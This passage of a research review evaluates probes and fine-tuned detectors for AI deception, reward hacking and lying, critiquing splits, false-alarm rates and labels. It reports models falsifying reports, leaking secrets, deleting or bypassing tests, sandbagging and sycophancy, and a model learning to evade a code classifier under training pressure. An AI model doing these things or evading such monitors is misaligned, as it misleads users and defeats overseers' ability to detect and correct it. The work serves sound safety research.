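The researchers trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each kind of deception, using GLM's activations at layer 27. The training data combined real trajectories with synthetic dialogues generated by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A probe's score for a trajectory is its highest score on any token. The combined detector in the table flags a trajectory if any of the three probes crosses its threshold.

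| Detector | Deceptive trajectories | Other trajectories | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three combined | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

These figures are rough because each missed trajectory lowers the TPR by almost three percentage points. The probe is also sensitive to its threshold. It catches 7 of the 37 falsifying trajectories at the 1% setting and all 37 at the 5% setting.

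The combined detector did worse than the falsification probe alone. At the 2% setting, it caught 14 of the 39 deceptive trajectories, while the falsification probe caught 21 of the 37 that contained falsification. Adding probes can reduce detection only if the thresholds become stricter, presumably to keep the joint false positive rate at 2%. Only two deceptive trajectories contained no falsification, so the other two probes had few additional cases to find, but their false alarms still counted towards the limit.

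For the same reason, the test provides very little evidence about the synthetic dialogues. The researchers needed those dialogues for concealment and equivocation, which rarely occur in the test without falsification.

The synthetic dialogues could also have introduced a shortcut. Gemini wrote deceptive and honest versions of each one, so its style alone can't separate the two. But mixing the dialogues with real trajectories weakens this safeguard. Suppose 50 of 100 synthetic dialogues contain concealment, compared with 20 of 1,000 real trajectories (these numbers are invented). Synthetic text is then 25 times as likely to contain concealment, so a probe can improve its training score by recognising synthetic text. This doesn't help in use, where all the text is real.

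The labels may favour the probe too. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the synthetic dialogues and judged the real trajectories. It may also have been the agent in the test, which the researchers identify only as a Gemini model. A probe that learned Gemini's criteria for deception would score well on this test even where those criteria are wrong. The judging procedure marks doubtful cases for human review, but the researchers don't report the results of any review.

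### An unstated split

The researchers don't explain how they split the trajectories into training and test sets. The test set contains 332 trajectories, while the judge reached a verdict on 468 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 459 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest may have been used for training, but this is a guess.

Even if no trajectory appears in both the training and test sets, the tasks probably overlap unless the researchers took care to prevent it. The benchmark has 477 task variants but only 257 underlying tasks, and 393 of the variants share their underlying task with at least one other. Nine models also attempted the same variants, so a probe could be trained on one agent's attempt at a task and tested on another's. If a particular email task usually ends in a false report, the probe could learn to recognise the task instead of the false report.

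*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) uses a stricter design. An agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and is told never to share it. A second agent asks for it over up to 20 rounds. A probe reads the first agent's activations at each model call, before the model writes anything, and predicts whether that call will leak the secret. Raghav trained the probe on five scenarios and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six, and kept related episodes on the same side of the split.

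For Qwen3-32B, the AUROC on these unseen scenarios was 0.96. A probe can therefore score highly on scenarios left out of its training, although all six scenarios follow the same template and are less varied than the tasks in *AgentDecept*. Until somebody repeats the *AgentDecept* test with separate tasks for training and testing, its score of 0.979 is best read as an optimistic estimate.

### False alarms per turn, detections per trajectory

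The TPR and FPR in *AgentDecept* count different things. The FPR is the share of neutral turns that the probe flags, while the TPR is the share of deceptive trajectories in which it flags anything at all. A trajectory averages 16 turns, so the probe has many chances to raise an alarm. If each turn of a clean trajectory independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

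1 − 0.98^16 = 28%.

More turns also raise the detection rate, because an alarm on an honest turn of a deceptive trajectory counts as a detection. A probe that flagged 2% of turns at random would catch 28% of deceptive trajectories. At the 1% setting it would catch 15%, not far below the falsification probe's 18.9%.

The AUROC, however, implies that the falsification probe flagged far fewer than 28% of clean trajectories. At the 2% setting, it missed 43.2% of the deceptive trajectories. Any clean trajectory above the threshold scores higher than all of those. If a share f of clean trajectories is above the threshold, at least f × 0.432 of all pairs are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 leaves room for only 0.021, so

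f ≤ 0.021 / 0.432 = 4.9%.

This assumes that the AUROC and the TPR use the same trajectory scores.

| FPR per turn | Clean trajectories flagged if turns are independent | Most that the AUROC allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 28% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 56% | No useful limit |

The 2% per turn and the 4.9% are hard to reconcile if they describe the same trajectories, because each flagged trajectory would need six or seven false alarms on average. Either the false alarms are concentrated in a few trajectories, or the researchers set the thresholds on turns from other trajectories. They don't report the share of clean trajectories flagged, which would settle the question.

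Suppose an agent deceives the user in 20 of 1,000 tasks, roughly the rate the judge found for GPT-6 Astra. If all 20 were falsifications, the falsification probe would catch about 11 of them at the 2% setting. It would also flag up to 48 clean trajectories under the AUROC limit, but 270 if the turns were independent.

At its threshold, Raghav's probe flagged 5% of calls in ordinary episodes. Episodes in which the agent kept refusing to share the secret had a median of 23 calls, which would give 69% of them at least one false alarm if calls were independent. The actual share was 59%, so the false alarms clustered somewhat, but a 5% rate per call is still far too high for stopping an agent.

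At that threshold, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. When Raghav raised it until about 5% of refusing episodes had a false alarm, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the time of the leak. He chose this stricter threshold on the test episodes to illustrate the trade-off. When he chose it on the training episodes instead, it flagged 29% of refusing test episodes. A threshold can therefore fail badly on new episodes even when the same model produced both sets, so the missing details about *AgentDecept*'s split and thresholds matter more.

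### Monitoring a writer and judging a transcript

Raghav's probe monitors the model that wrote the replies. He saved the agent's prompts and ran them through that model again, which gave essentially the same activations the model had when it began each reply. *AgentDecept* instead evaluates a transcript with a probe on the activations of a model that read the transcript but did not write it.

Monitoring requires access to the writer's weights, but it takes very little compute and can raise an alarm before the model acts. Judging works on transcripts from any model, including closed ones, but a second model has to process the whole transcript.

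That second model could judge the trajectories itself, without a probe. Engels, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe. He lists efficiency as one exception, but he is referring to probes on the model's own output. *AgentDecept* doesn't compare its probe with GLM's own verdicts, or with a classifier that sees only the text.

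Such comparisons can change how we interpret a probe's result. Raghav trained a simple classifier on the words in the agent's input, with the secret masked. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe, a difference within the margin of error. A commercial monitor that read the same conversation but was not trained on his labels scored 0.75. Most of the probe's advantage over this monitor therefore came from training on labelled examples, and reading activations added little. The same may be true of *AgentDecept*'s probes.

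Raghav also replayed leaking calls with the rule changed to permit sharing, and the probe's scores hardly changed. The probe seems mainly to detect that the agent is about to disclose the secret, whether or not it has permission. So even a probe with access to the writer's activations may not detect an intention to break a rule.

What could the writer's activations add? Ashuach and colleagues divide the information in a model's activations into two parts:

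h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private.

The symbol ⊕ means that the activations contain both a public part and a private part. The public part describes the text and is available to any model that reads the text. The private part describes the particular model's internal state, such as whether it has recalled a fact. When GLM reads a Gemini transcript, the private part describes GLM's state, not Gemini's.

For some labels, a probe doesn't need the monitored model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues predicted whether a model would solve problems from GSM1K, a set of mathematics questions, and found that probes on another model's activations often did better than probes on its own. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best probe on another model had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher at the best layer, on problems where the two models' results differed. The other models included one with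 32 billion parameters, which may have been better at judging how hard a problem was.

On factual questions, a model's own activations had no advantage over another model's in the early layers. A small advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and tended to grow from there, which would make sense if it came from the model's attempt to recall the answer. Detecting deception may or may not depend on the model's own activations in this way. *AgentDecept*'s labels depend on a conflict between the agent's report and the record, which another model can also read. But a developer worried about an agent that hides its goals without a visible contradiction needs information that is only in the agent's own activations.

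For a direct comparison, the researchers would have an open-weight agent perform the tasks, then train one probe on the agent's activations and another on GLM's, using the same transcripts and labels. To find out whether a probe detects GLM's own deception, they would also have to test it on runs where GLM performs the tasks itself.

### Training on a smaller model's conversations

*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a monitoring probe can be trained on another model's text. Because examples were scarce, as usual, Jao and Lampinen trained probes on a smaller model's conversations, then used them on conversations in which the target model wrote its own replies.

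The probes predict how strongly a conversation will show a behaviour such as sycophancy or blackmail, either now or in later turns. A judge model gives each turn a score r_t between 0 and 1, and the probe learns to predict

V_t = r_t + 0.9 × V_{t+1}.

If the scores in a three-turn conversation are 0, 0 and 1, the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the early turns get credit for leading to the behaviour. When a conversation has several continuations, one version of the probe uses the average of their values and another uses the highest.

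For the transfer, Jao and Lampinen kept the conversations and judge scores from Gemma 3 4B. They ran the conversations through a larger target model and trained a linear probe to predict the original scores from the new activations. They then used the probe to choose which branches of new conversations with the target model to continue, and recorded the highest judge score each search reached. A better probe should lead to a higher score. The table shows averages over 18 behaviours for the two versions of the probe.

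| Target model | Branches chosen at random | Probe trained on the target's own conversations | Probe trained on Gemma 3 4B's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.79 and 0.80 | 0.79 and 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 | – | 0.79 and 0.79 |

For the 12B and 27B models, training on the smaller model's text instead of the model's own made no measurable difference. The average difference was at most 0.011, and each transferred probe did better on 7 to 9 of the 18 behaviours. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, the transferred probes beat random choice on 15 of the 18 behaviours, but no probe was trained on that model's own conversations for comparison.

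This result is useful, partly because transfer could also have failed if the models responded differently to the same conversations. The values reflect what Gemma 3 4B did next, and a message that leads a small model into sycophancy may not work on a larger one. Similar conversations apparently lead all of these models towards the behaviours, but the models belong to one family, and Jao and Lampinen haven't tested transfer between families.

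A weak probe can also do fairly well on this test. Random choice already reaches 0.72 and a probe adds less than 0.1, and the results don't rule out differences of about 0.03 between the two kinds of training. The search keeps four of eight candidates at each step, so the probe only has to rank promising branches in the top half. It never has to keep false alarms below a fixed rate. Jao and Lampinen do not report how accurately the transferred probes classify the target's own replies.

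These probes also read some text that has the same author in training and in use. Each reading averages the activations over a user's message and the model's reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user in the new conversations. If a pushy message strongly predicts where the conversation is heading, the probe can do well without learning much from the reply. A probe that reads only the model's own words would not have the user's message to rely on.

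### How the examples are paired

Before this work, Jao and Lampinen compared four ways of making training pairs for probes that detect a behaviour. In each, they started with a conversation that showed the behaviour and produced a matching one that didn't. They tested each probe on new pairs of its own kind and of the other three kinds. The figures are medians over behaviours and two models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B.

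| How they made the contrasting conversation | AUROC on pairs of the same kind | Mean AUROC on the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to an earlier turn and sampled again | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Made a minimal edit to the reply | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Had a separate model write the reply | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Sampled again under a different system prompt | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The experiment with the separate model's replies shows the authorship problem. The probe performed very well on the kind of pair it was trained on, but close to chance on the others. Jao and Lampinen think it learned to recognise the separate model's style.

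But training a probe only on the model's own text did not guarantee that it would transfer. The worst probe was trained on replies sampled under a different system prompt, and Jao and Lampinen suspect that it relied on reply length. Probes trained on minimally edited text, which is off-policy, transferred about as well as those trained on fresh samples. In these comparisons, irrelevant differences between the two texts in a pair mattered more than whether the text had been edited.

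Training on an equal mix of the four kinds of pairs gave a mean AUROC of 0.72 across the four test sets. Jao and Lampinen recommend mixing as the simplest protection against such shortcuts. Their test doesn't show how well a probe trained this way would do on an unfamiliar kind of text, because the training mix included every kind of pair in the test.

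## Reward hacking: probes facing a model that further training has changed

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the failing test instead of fixing the program. Training a model to score well can teach it such shortcuts, so a developer may want a probe that keeps working as the model changes.

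Suppose the shop trains its laptop chatbot further on customer ratings but keeps the probe from before the update. The probe was trained on f_old(x_old), the old chatbot's activations on its own replies, but is now applied to f_new(x_new), the updated chatbot's activations on its own replies. The old replies are now off-policy text, even though no other model wrote them, because the updated chatbot would write something different. The updated chatbot also produces different activations for the same words.

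### The same text after an update

Researchers can measure the second effect alone by keeping the text fixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) shows the same candidate solutions, at every stage of training, to a model that is learning to reward-hack.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) kept users' prompts fixed and trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes were then applied unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat version and a version trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes still worked about as well. Their AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to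 +0.027.

A rotation of this size should do little harm. If the two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds, rotating the probe's direction by an angle θ leaves it with cos θ of the separation between them. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of d = 1.81. A 30° rotation reduces d to 1.81 × 0.87 = 1.57, which gives an AUROC of 0.87. The near right angle that Asvin G. and Lindsey found after swapping in another model's replies would leave almost no separation. A change of text can therefore matter more than a change of weights, though the two rotations were measured for different properties.

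The default threshold transferred less well. At that threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, although their AUROC on the second test set changed by at most 0.042. A developer would therefore have to reset the threshold after the update.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which reward hacking usually arises, may change a model's activations less than training on another model's text does. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the available reinforcement-learning versions of his base models had almost the same activations as the originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. After training on DeepSeek-R1's text, the similarities were 0.79 to 0.96.

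An old probe can also fail when the model's weights stay the same. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied prompt tuning and prefix tuning, which add learned vectors ahead of the input. A probe that scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original activations scored 0.16 to 0.73 after tuning. But padding of the same length lowered scores similarly, so the drop doesn't show that the model was working differently.

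### A monitor trained on the two extremes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested a monitor on models it had not seen in training, with both the weights and the text changed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B on mixtures of ordinary instructions and School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weaknesses in how a task is scored. Reward-hacking examples made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of each mixture. For each model, they trained the monitor only on the 0% and 100% versions, then tested it on all six.

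Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor on activations recorded while the 0% and 100% versions generated their own answers to prompts, not while they read the dataset's text. They passed the activations from the last four layers through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a list of mostly inactive features. Linear classifiers then scored every token, and the monitor flagged an answer if the average score reached 0.5.

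The table shows the F1 of the monitor's verdicts, with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the reference.

| Share of reward-hacking examples | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The training labels behind these good scores record which version of the model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack, so an honest answer from the 100% version is labeled as reward hacking. The two versions also have different weights, so the monitor could tell them apart even if they wrote the same words.

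F1 doesn't show whether the monitor detects hacks or only recognises the fine-tuning. If GPT-4o judged 92.5% of the answers from Llama's 100% version to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would reach the same F1 of 0.961. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report the actual share. The perfect scores at 0% are also hard to interpret, since F1 for hacks is undefined when there are none. They may be F1 scores for honest answers instead, or averages over both classes.

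The monitor's average score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in the fine-tuning data, steadily for Falcon and Llama and less clearly for Qwen. A monitor that detected only the fine-tuning would probably show the same pattern. A better test would check whether a single model fine-tuned on mixed data gets higher scores for its hacks than for its honest answers.

The mixed versions are also an easy test of how a probe handles unseen models. They start from the same weights as the two training versions and learn from the same two datasets, so they probably fall somewhere between those two versions. The results are weak evidence of how well a probe would work after an update that changes the model in a different way.

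### Labelling the behaviour instead of the model

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided the authorship problem by having one model write both classes. Qwen3-8B produced 173,561 trajectories, each with up to three attempts at a programming problem and test feedback between attempts. In some runs the model could edit the test file as well as its solution, and in others the tests were read-only.

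This text is on-policy, but the prompts encouraged cheating. They told the model to pass the tests "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and the read-only version added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. An earlier read-only prompt without this permission produced no cheating in 160 attempts.

GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the trajectories based on their final files and test results. A rule labelled the rest honest because they had failed the visible tests without changing the test file. A human annotator, who used a language model to help read the code, agreed with the labels on 97% of a sample of 305.

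Each positive label marks an attempted shortcut, whether or not it worked. An agent that deletes one failing test may still fail another, but a developer would want to know about the deletion anyway. Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on problems with editable tests, training probes on 294 positive examples of either attempted or successful shortcuts. The probes trained on attempts ranked new attempts above honest work with an AUROC of 0.94. Those trained on successes reached 0.44, worse than guessing, even though the same model had written all the text.

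The test set used 315 problems that did not appear in training. Jiang and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a probe could not raise its score by detecting which problems the model tends to cheat on.

| Detector | Extra tokens to process | AUROC within problems | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations from generation (average of the eight highest token scores) | 0 | 0.987 | 92% |
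| Classifier on 22 features of the final files | 0 | 0.985 | 75% |
| Several generation probes plus the file features | 0 | 0.997 | 99% |
| Probe on a replay of the final files | 432 | 0.998 | 98% |
| Probe after a fixed question, final files only | 459 | 0.993 | 91% |
| Probe after a fixed question, whole conversation | 369 | 0.990 | 93% |

The replay places the final files directly after the first prompt and leaves out any attempts in between. For solutions that took several attempts, this makes the text off-policy, yet the replay probe did at least as well as the generation probes. The replay probe was both trained and tested on replays, so the context was changed in the same way each time.

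The file features had nearly as high an AUROC as a single generation probe, which suggests that most of these shortcuts are visible in the code. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the file features reached an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for the generation probes. Almost all of Llama's shortcuts were edits to the test file, which are easy to spot without activations.

The main results don't test the probes on a kind of cheating missing from their training data, which included problems with both editable and read-only tests. Jiang and colleagues also trained probes only on problems with editable tests, where 98% of the shortcuts in the test set changed the test file. They then tested these probes on read-only problems, where the model cheated by writing expected outputs into its solution. An attention probe scored 0.67 and a last-token probe 0.59, but a probe that averages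 the eight highest token scores reached 0.96. Training on both settings raised all the probes to at least 0.995. Using text from the monitored model therefore did not make up for missing examples of a kind of cheating, although the probe that averages the highest scores lost much less than the others.

Synthetic examples can also work across tasks. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Bergen and colleagues in which probes trained on synthetic examples of reward hacking worked in evaluation environments they were not trained on, though the model itself had not changed.

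Jiang and colleagues also tested prompts that did not encourage cheating. On the read-only problems, a neutral prompt produced only 37 shortcuts in 4,000 trajectories. At the threshold that gave an FPR of 1% on the main test set, the eight-token probe caught 73% of them and flagged 0.1% of the honest trajectories. When the tests were editable, removing the encouragement hardly changed how often the model cheated. The probe caught 82% of those shortcuts but flagged 3% of the honest trajectories.

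### The probe as training continues

To see how the probes cope with a changing model, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning on read-only problems. Without a penalty for cheating, more than 80% of its passing solutions were soon shortcuts. In other runs, they used a probe's score as a penalty:

reward = (1 if the solution passes the visible tests, otherwise 0) − λ × probe score.

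The probe stayed frozen during training. With λ = 10, the eight-token probe's AUROC on the model's new passing solutions was 0.999 in the first 20 steps and 0.94 in steps 61 to 120. The second figure is imprecise because only 36 shortcuts were left to detect, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.00.

These runs differ from an ordinary update because the model had an incentive to lower the probe's score. A run that based the penalty on a classifier of the code's text instead is closer to an ordinary update. The model learned to cheat without the telltale comments, and by step 240 the classifier's AUROC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. A generation probe not used in this training still flagged 96% of the new shortcuts. Most of those shortcuts came from a few runs, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that a probe can keep working after the model changes how it cheats.

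### The same question after every reply

The probes "after a fixed question" in the table use a design from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues. Each example is a chat followed by the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the supplied answer "Yes". The probe reads the activations at the end of that answer:

h = f_l(chat, question, "Yes").

As with the follow-up questions in FIBS, the probe reads the same token after a truth and after a lie, so the token itself can't reveal the label. The probe could still learn a shortcut, because the model's activations at "Yes" can contain information about the chat's length or style. The "Yes" is also off-policy whenever the model would have answered "No".

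The FIBS probes also read a supplied "No" and subtract its score. With only one answer, nothing cancels a general shift in the scores.

Such a shift may matter once the model changes. Jiang and colleagues ran the same 319 solutions through the original Qwen3-8B and 71 versions of it that had been trained further. They converted the activations into probabilities over words, calculated the average difference between cheating and honest solutions, and compared this difference before and after further training. The cosine between the old and new differences averaged 0.95 over the code but only 0.61 at the fixed answer. Part of this gap may arise because the first figure averages over hundreds of tokens and the second uses one.

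The scores of honest solutions also rose, even though the training rewarded low scores. In runs with λ = 2 and a fixed-question probe trained on an earlier, less complete set of labels, honest passing solutions had an average score of 0.30 in steps 140 to 240 and 0.37 in steps 260 to 360. In the matching runs with a generation probe, the average stayed at about 0.01. Subtracting the score for "No" might remove some of the rise.

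*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) summarises the *Atlas* and related work as showing that training a model against a probe can teach the model to evade the probe instead of behaving better. It says the outcome depends on the probe's quality, the training method and how strongly the training limits changes to the model.

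## Lies: detectors trained on a model's own lies still failed on new kinds

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report training lie detectors on open-weight models' own lies. The detectors became very good at the kinds of lie they had trained on but remained mediocre at other kinds. This suggests that training on text by another author is not the only reason lie detectors fail.

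These detectors are fine-tuned language models, not probes. Hopkins and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the same model that had told the lies, so that it would read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with A for yes or B for no. The results are therefore better evidence about the training data than about probes. A fine-tuned model can draw on all its layers, which should help it find a general sign of lying if there is one, but it can also learn more shortcuts than a probe can.

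### Getting a model to lie

Hopkins and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model knows it is false. To find out what the model knows, they first asked each question in a neutral setting. They then asked it again under pressure, such as a threat or an assigned role. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a candidate lie and challenged the model, for example by asking "Are you sure?", to see whether it kept its answer. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and removed borderline cases.

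In one example, the model named a rainbow table as a quick way to crack passwords. When the user mentioned before asking that they wanted to read their boss's email without permission, the model chose "brute force attack" instead.

The researchers built 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. The table shows the main kinds of lie.

| Kind of lie | Source of pressure | Example |
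|---|---|---|
| Factual lie | A role whose interests conflict with the facts | A publicist denies a client's criminal conviction |
| Sandbagging (hiding an ability) | A penalty for doing well, or a harmful request | A chess program picks a worse move because a high rating would lead to its deletion |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Earlier examples in which a star marks the right answer | The model picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star |
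| Role-play | An employer who prefers a cover story | A spokesperson blames a drug recall on packaging instead of contamination |
| Sycophancy | A user who states a wrong opinion | The model drops its own answer and agrees |

How often models lied depended mostly on the setting. Every model lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging scenarios, but in fewer than about 32% of the sycophancy scenarios. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing the setting instead of the lie. On a test set with equal numbers of sandbagging and sycophancy transcripts, flagging every sandbagging transcript and no others would give an AUROC of at least 0.72. Hopkins and colleagues trained and tested on equal numbers of lies and truths, which removes this shortcut if they balanced each setting separately, but they don't say whether they did.

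### Familiar lies and new ones

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers asked the models whether a transcript contained a lie. Qwen3-235B was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models did little better than guessing. Models generally did better when asked about another AI's lie than about their own.

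The score for Qwen3-235B doesn't show that it can sense its own lies. GPT-5 produced the labels by reading the transcripts and some background data, so another capable reader will tend to agree with those labels. Some lies were also easy to spot. In one setting, a debate under interrogation, the system prompt told the model to lie.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models because these had room to improve. They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples covering half the kinds of lie, then tested it on the other kinds. There was some reason for optimism, since *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) had found that fine-tuning on generic anti-deception data was among the best techniques tested.

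On the kinds of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning it. If the bell-curve formula holds, at a false positive rate of 1% the detector would catch half the lies of the kinds it was trained on, but only 6% to 9% of the others.

Detectors transferred best between similar settings. Training on one form of sycophancy helped detect other forms. Training on a task in which models denied an ability involving ASCII text helped detect sandbagging at chess, where the model also pretends to be less capable than it is. Apart from this, sandbagging was almost impossible to detect with detectors trained on other kinds of lies, and training on factual lies did not help detect lies in role-play.

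More varied training data did not help either. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and it didn't carry over to new kinds of lie. McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations also improved quickly with a few dozen labelled examples, but those examples came from the setting where the probes would be used.

### What the detectors may have learned

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that a model may have no access to the reason for its answer. In the starred questions, the star may determine which answer the model picks, while a separate process writes the justification from the content of the question. The model would then be making up a plausible reason instead of hiding the real one, and training could not teach it to report the real one. Researchers who train models to confess to their mistakes face the same difficulty.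 A detector could still succeed on these questions by checking whether the chosen answer has a star, but that check would not detect any other kind of lie.

The other two explanations concern the labels. Some apparent lies may be reflexes, and some prompts may change what the model believes, making its answer honest. If so, a detector could score well by learning what each setting looks like. It would learn to spot agreement for sycophancy and denials of ability for sandbagging.

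### When a model's own falsehood is a lie

Both explanations come from Smith and colleagues, who argued in November 2025 that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception to test detectors on. To tell whether a model's own text is deceptive, developers have to work out what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

Smith and colleagues distinguish strategic deception from reflexes. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can test for the difference by changing the circumstances so that the lie no longer serves its purpose. A reflex will continue, but strategic deception should stop, as a poker player stops bluffing when the opponent can see the cards.

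Role-play is harder to classify. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility and has to tell the President whether anyone has broken in. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the break-in, but it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, even describing the agent's posture. MASK would count this as dishonest, although Gemini may have taken the prompt as a request for fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

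A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim when asked to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. But a procedure like Hopkins and colleagues', which compares a neutral answer with a later one, would treat "I am Qwen" as a candidate lie.

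Such labels are uncertain. Hopkins and colleagues found that GPT-5's review changed about 25% of theirs. The problem was worst for sycophancy. They had originally counted an answer as sycophantic if it moved towards the user's opinion, but any change to a prompt can move some answers at random. Suppose mentioning the user's opinion moves 10% of answers towards it and 10% away from it. The opinion then has no net effect, but the original rule would still label 10% of the answers as lies.

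The revised labels are also imperfect, since GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on only 53 of 65 examples (82%). If its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's scores and affected both classes equally, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 0.82 against these labels, but the fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95. The sample is small and some of the disagreements may be the human's mistakes, but the detectors probably learned patterns in GPT-5's mistakes along with its correct judgments. High scores on familiar lies therefore don't show that the detectors recognise lying, even within those settings.

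GPT-5 was instructed to compare each statement with the evidence and not to infer intent. This makes labelling more consistent, but it changes what the detector learns because the labels, like those in *AgentDecept*, mark contradictions that a reader can find and don't show whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

Labels can be wrong even when the model was instructed to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports that 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive in one dataset of instructed lies may not be deceptive, because the model gave the correct answer anyway.

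Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties. They think most of them are worth pursuing, but that none is sufficient.

| Approach | Why it might help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention | Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to know what the model believes, and whether fiction counts |
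| Take the labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is hard to misread | Deception without a written plan gets the label "honest", and a detector may only learn to spot the plan |
| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Researchers know which belief they intended | The model may learn to repeat a claim without believing it |
| Study agents at work | Actions can contradict words and so reveal beliefs | Real cases have many possible explanations, and some may be reflexes |
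| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can check it without clear examples of strategic deception |

The researchers also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards bluffing, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information. The test would have to use several different games, because in a game such as Werewolf, where some players have secret roles, a detector could do well just by identifying each player's role.

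### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Probes on frozen activations have similar trouble with new kinds of lie. A 2026 test covered five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, but fell to 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, when they were tested on a different one. Probes trained on role-playing usually scored sandbagging lies as less deceptive than honest answers, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273.

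In this test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the text, including the text used to train and test the smaller models' probes. A change of author between training and testing therefore can't explain the drop. A change of format may explain part of it, because the role-playing examples are free dialogues and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 within the sandbagging data, which suggests those examples contain an easy shortcut.

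A shared format can also make transfer look better than it is. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested them on each of the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations. But the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise it.

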